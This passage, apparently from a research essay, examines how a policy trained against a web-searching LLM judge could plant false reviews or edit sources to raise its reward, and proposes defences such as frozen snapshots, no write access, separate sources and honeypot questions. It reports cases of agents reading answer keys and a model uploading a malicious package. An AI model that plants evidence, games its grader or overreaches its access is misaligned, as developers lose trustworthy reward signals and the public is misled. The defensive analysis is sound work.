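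The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) confirmed the map edit in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), called it unauthorised and apologised. On 18 November, it removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had been fired. ISW has not confirmed the firing. The reports don't prove that the person who changed the map had bet on the outcome, so that motive is only suspected.

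The case comes close to meeting the conditions for planting. Somebody could edit the source, the change appeared before the deadline, and the rules of the bet ensured that the site would consult the map and accept it. The chances of retrieval and belief were therefore both close to 1, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 in the invented example. Weighting sources by credibility wouldn't have helped, because the map was the reputable source.

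Checking a second source might have helped. Other groups map the same war, and CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* reports that several contracts named one of these maps, DeepStateMap.Live, as a second source. But under the contracts, it would be used only if ISW's map was unavailable, so nobody had to compare the two.

ISW now puts a note on the map while its staff are making changes, and replaces the note when the day's version is final. A judge could similarly ignore a record until its publisher has marked it as final. That would keep a brief edit like this one from affecting the judge, but not an edit the publisher fails to notice.

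### Keeping the evidence out of the policy's reach

*Truthgate* gives the clearest evidence that a judge can catch cheating when it has a record the agent can't change. When the judge read what the agents handed in, they fooled it whenever those materials were false or contained no trace of the cheating. When the same judge read a copy kept by the software that ran the agents, it caught everything that a separate scorer with access to signed logs caught. In another part of the study, where the judge also had a record the agent couldn't change, it flagged a real cheat by a Claude Sonnet model that this scorer missed.

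For claims about the past, a developer can get much the same protection from a frozen snapshot, like the saved pages in the Binary RAR training. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also hides the documents from the policy, which sees only the question, while the judge receives a source passage and a list of criteria. The snapshot should also predate earlier versions of the policy, because text from a model that the public has used for a year may already be on the web.

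A date limit takes less work than a snapshot but is more likely to let newer text through. Han and colleagues told Perplexity's agents to use only pages from before a test's release. The filter relies on the date Perplexity has stored for each page, so a page with missing data may get through. A forum thread from 2023 may also keep its date when somebody adds a comment in 2026, whereas a snapshot from 2023 can't contain that comment.

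Another remedy is to train the policy without write access. Blocking obvious actions such as posting and submitting forms isn't enough, since search queries and short links also leave records. A stricter setup would answer the policy's requests from stored pages and never pass them to the live web. The developer also has to test that the barrier works. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In October 2026, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably.

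If the policy does need the live web, the developer can exclude pages the policy could have written or edited. *SEEDS* (2026) already does a version of this inside the training loop. It tracks which text the search environment inserted and counts only that text in the reward, so the policy can't pass off text from its own answer as a search result. But a review that the policy posted online and later retrieved would arrive through the search environment like any other page. To catch it, the developer would have to log every site the policy wrote to and remove those pages from the judge's results.

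Such a log can't be complete, because it covers the developer's own runs but not copies of the model that customers operate, as TomWikiAssist appears to have been. Other sites may also copy a planted page. Test designers put marks called canary strings in their data so that others can recognise and filter it, but Han and colleagues found that some people who re-uploaded the tests had removed them. A hidden mark in the policy's text would be equally easy to lose.

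A second judge can help if it uses separate sources. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) checked the gains from training with two judges not used in that training, including one from a different model family. This guards against a policy that has learned one judge's tendencies, but both judges saw identical prompts, so a planted page in a shared prompt could mislead them both.

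The next table continues the invented example, with the adviser receiving the lower of the two judges' scores. Each judge gives 0.8 if it treats a planted review as credible and 0.2 otherwise.

| Arrangement | Expected gain from planting |
|---|---|
| One judge | 0.144 |
| Two judges, same search results, independent decisions to believe | 0.058 |
| Two judges, separate sources, the policy plants in both | 0.035 |
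| Two judges, separate sources, the policy can write to only one | 0 |

The last row depends on a source that the policy can't reach, such as a hospital database. Using the lower score means that a true claim fails whenever one of the two sources lacks the evidence. A developer could instead have a person review cases where the sources disagree.

A developer can estimate the size of the problem by adding false reviews to a private copy of the judge's corpus and recording how often the judge retrieves and believes them. These measured rates can then replace the invented 0.6 and 0.4. To test the policy, the developer can let it post in a closed imitation of the web and check whether it writes anything that would help its score. If the policy plants documents in 1% of attempts, checking 300 attempts gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, provided that the checker recognises a planted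 document and the policy behaves as it would on the real web.

Developers can also detect cheating with a question that has no honest route to a good score. The developers in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* accidentally included a test case that was impossible to pass honestly, and the agents that read the answer key were exposed when they passed it. A developer could similarly ask the adviser about a supplement that doesn't exist. If the judge later finds satisfied customers, either somebody has invented them or the judge has confused the name with another product's.

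### When the evidence has to come later

An outcome judge can't use most of these remedies as they stand. If the adviser recommends the extract in January and the judge looks for results in July, the relevant pages appear between those dates, when the adviser can also plant its own. A snapshot or date limit from January would exclude the evidence along with the planted pages.

In January, before anyone knows the result, the developer can still choose sources that the policy can't edit. A regulator's final decision on the extract would qualify, but its raw list of reports from the public would not, because a policy could submit a report as easily as Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted its police tip. Patients' forum posts would then be a reason to search further, but not evidence for the score.

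Planting is less of a concern for widely covered events such as elections, because a policy could not easily plant enough documents to outweigh the many independent reports of the result. It is more of a concern when a policy advises one person about an obscure product, which has no such coverage.

A developer can also collect the outcomes directly, for example by asking a random sample of the people who took the extract to have a blood test for liver damage. The result never passes through the web, and the adviser can't change it by persuading the user that all is well. This method is slow and expensive and requires users' consent, so it would suit occasional checks better than producing millions of training scores.

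Training on old decisions is cheaper. The developer could ask the policy for advice as if it were 2019, then judge that advice using a snapshot from 2022, after the outcomes had appeared. A policy created in 2026 can't have written any of those pages. But it may have read about the outcomes during its training, so a high score could reflect memory instead of judgement. Old cases also can't be used to determine whether the new extract harms the liver. Until a reviewed record or a direct measurement exists, it is safest to leave that claim out of the policy's reward.
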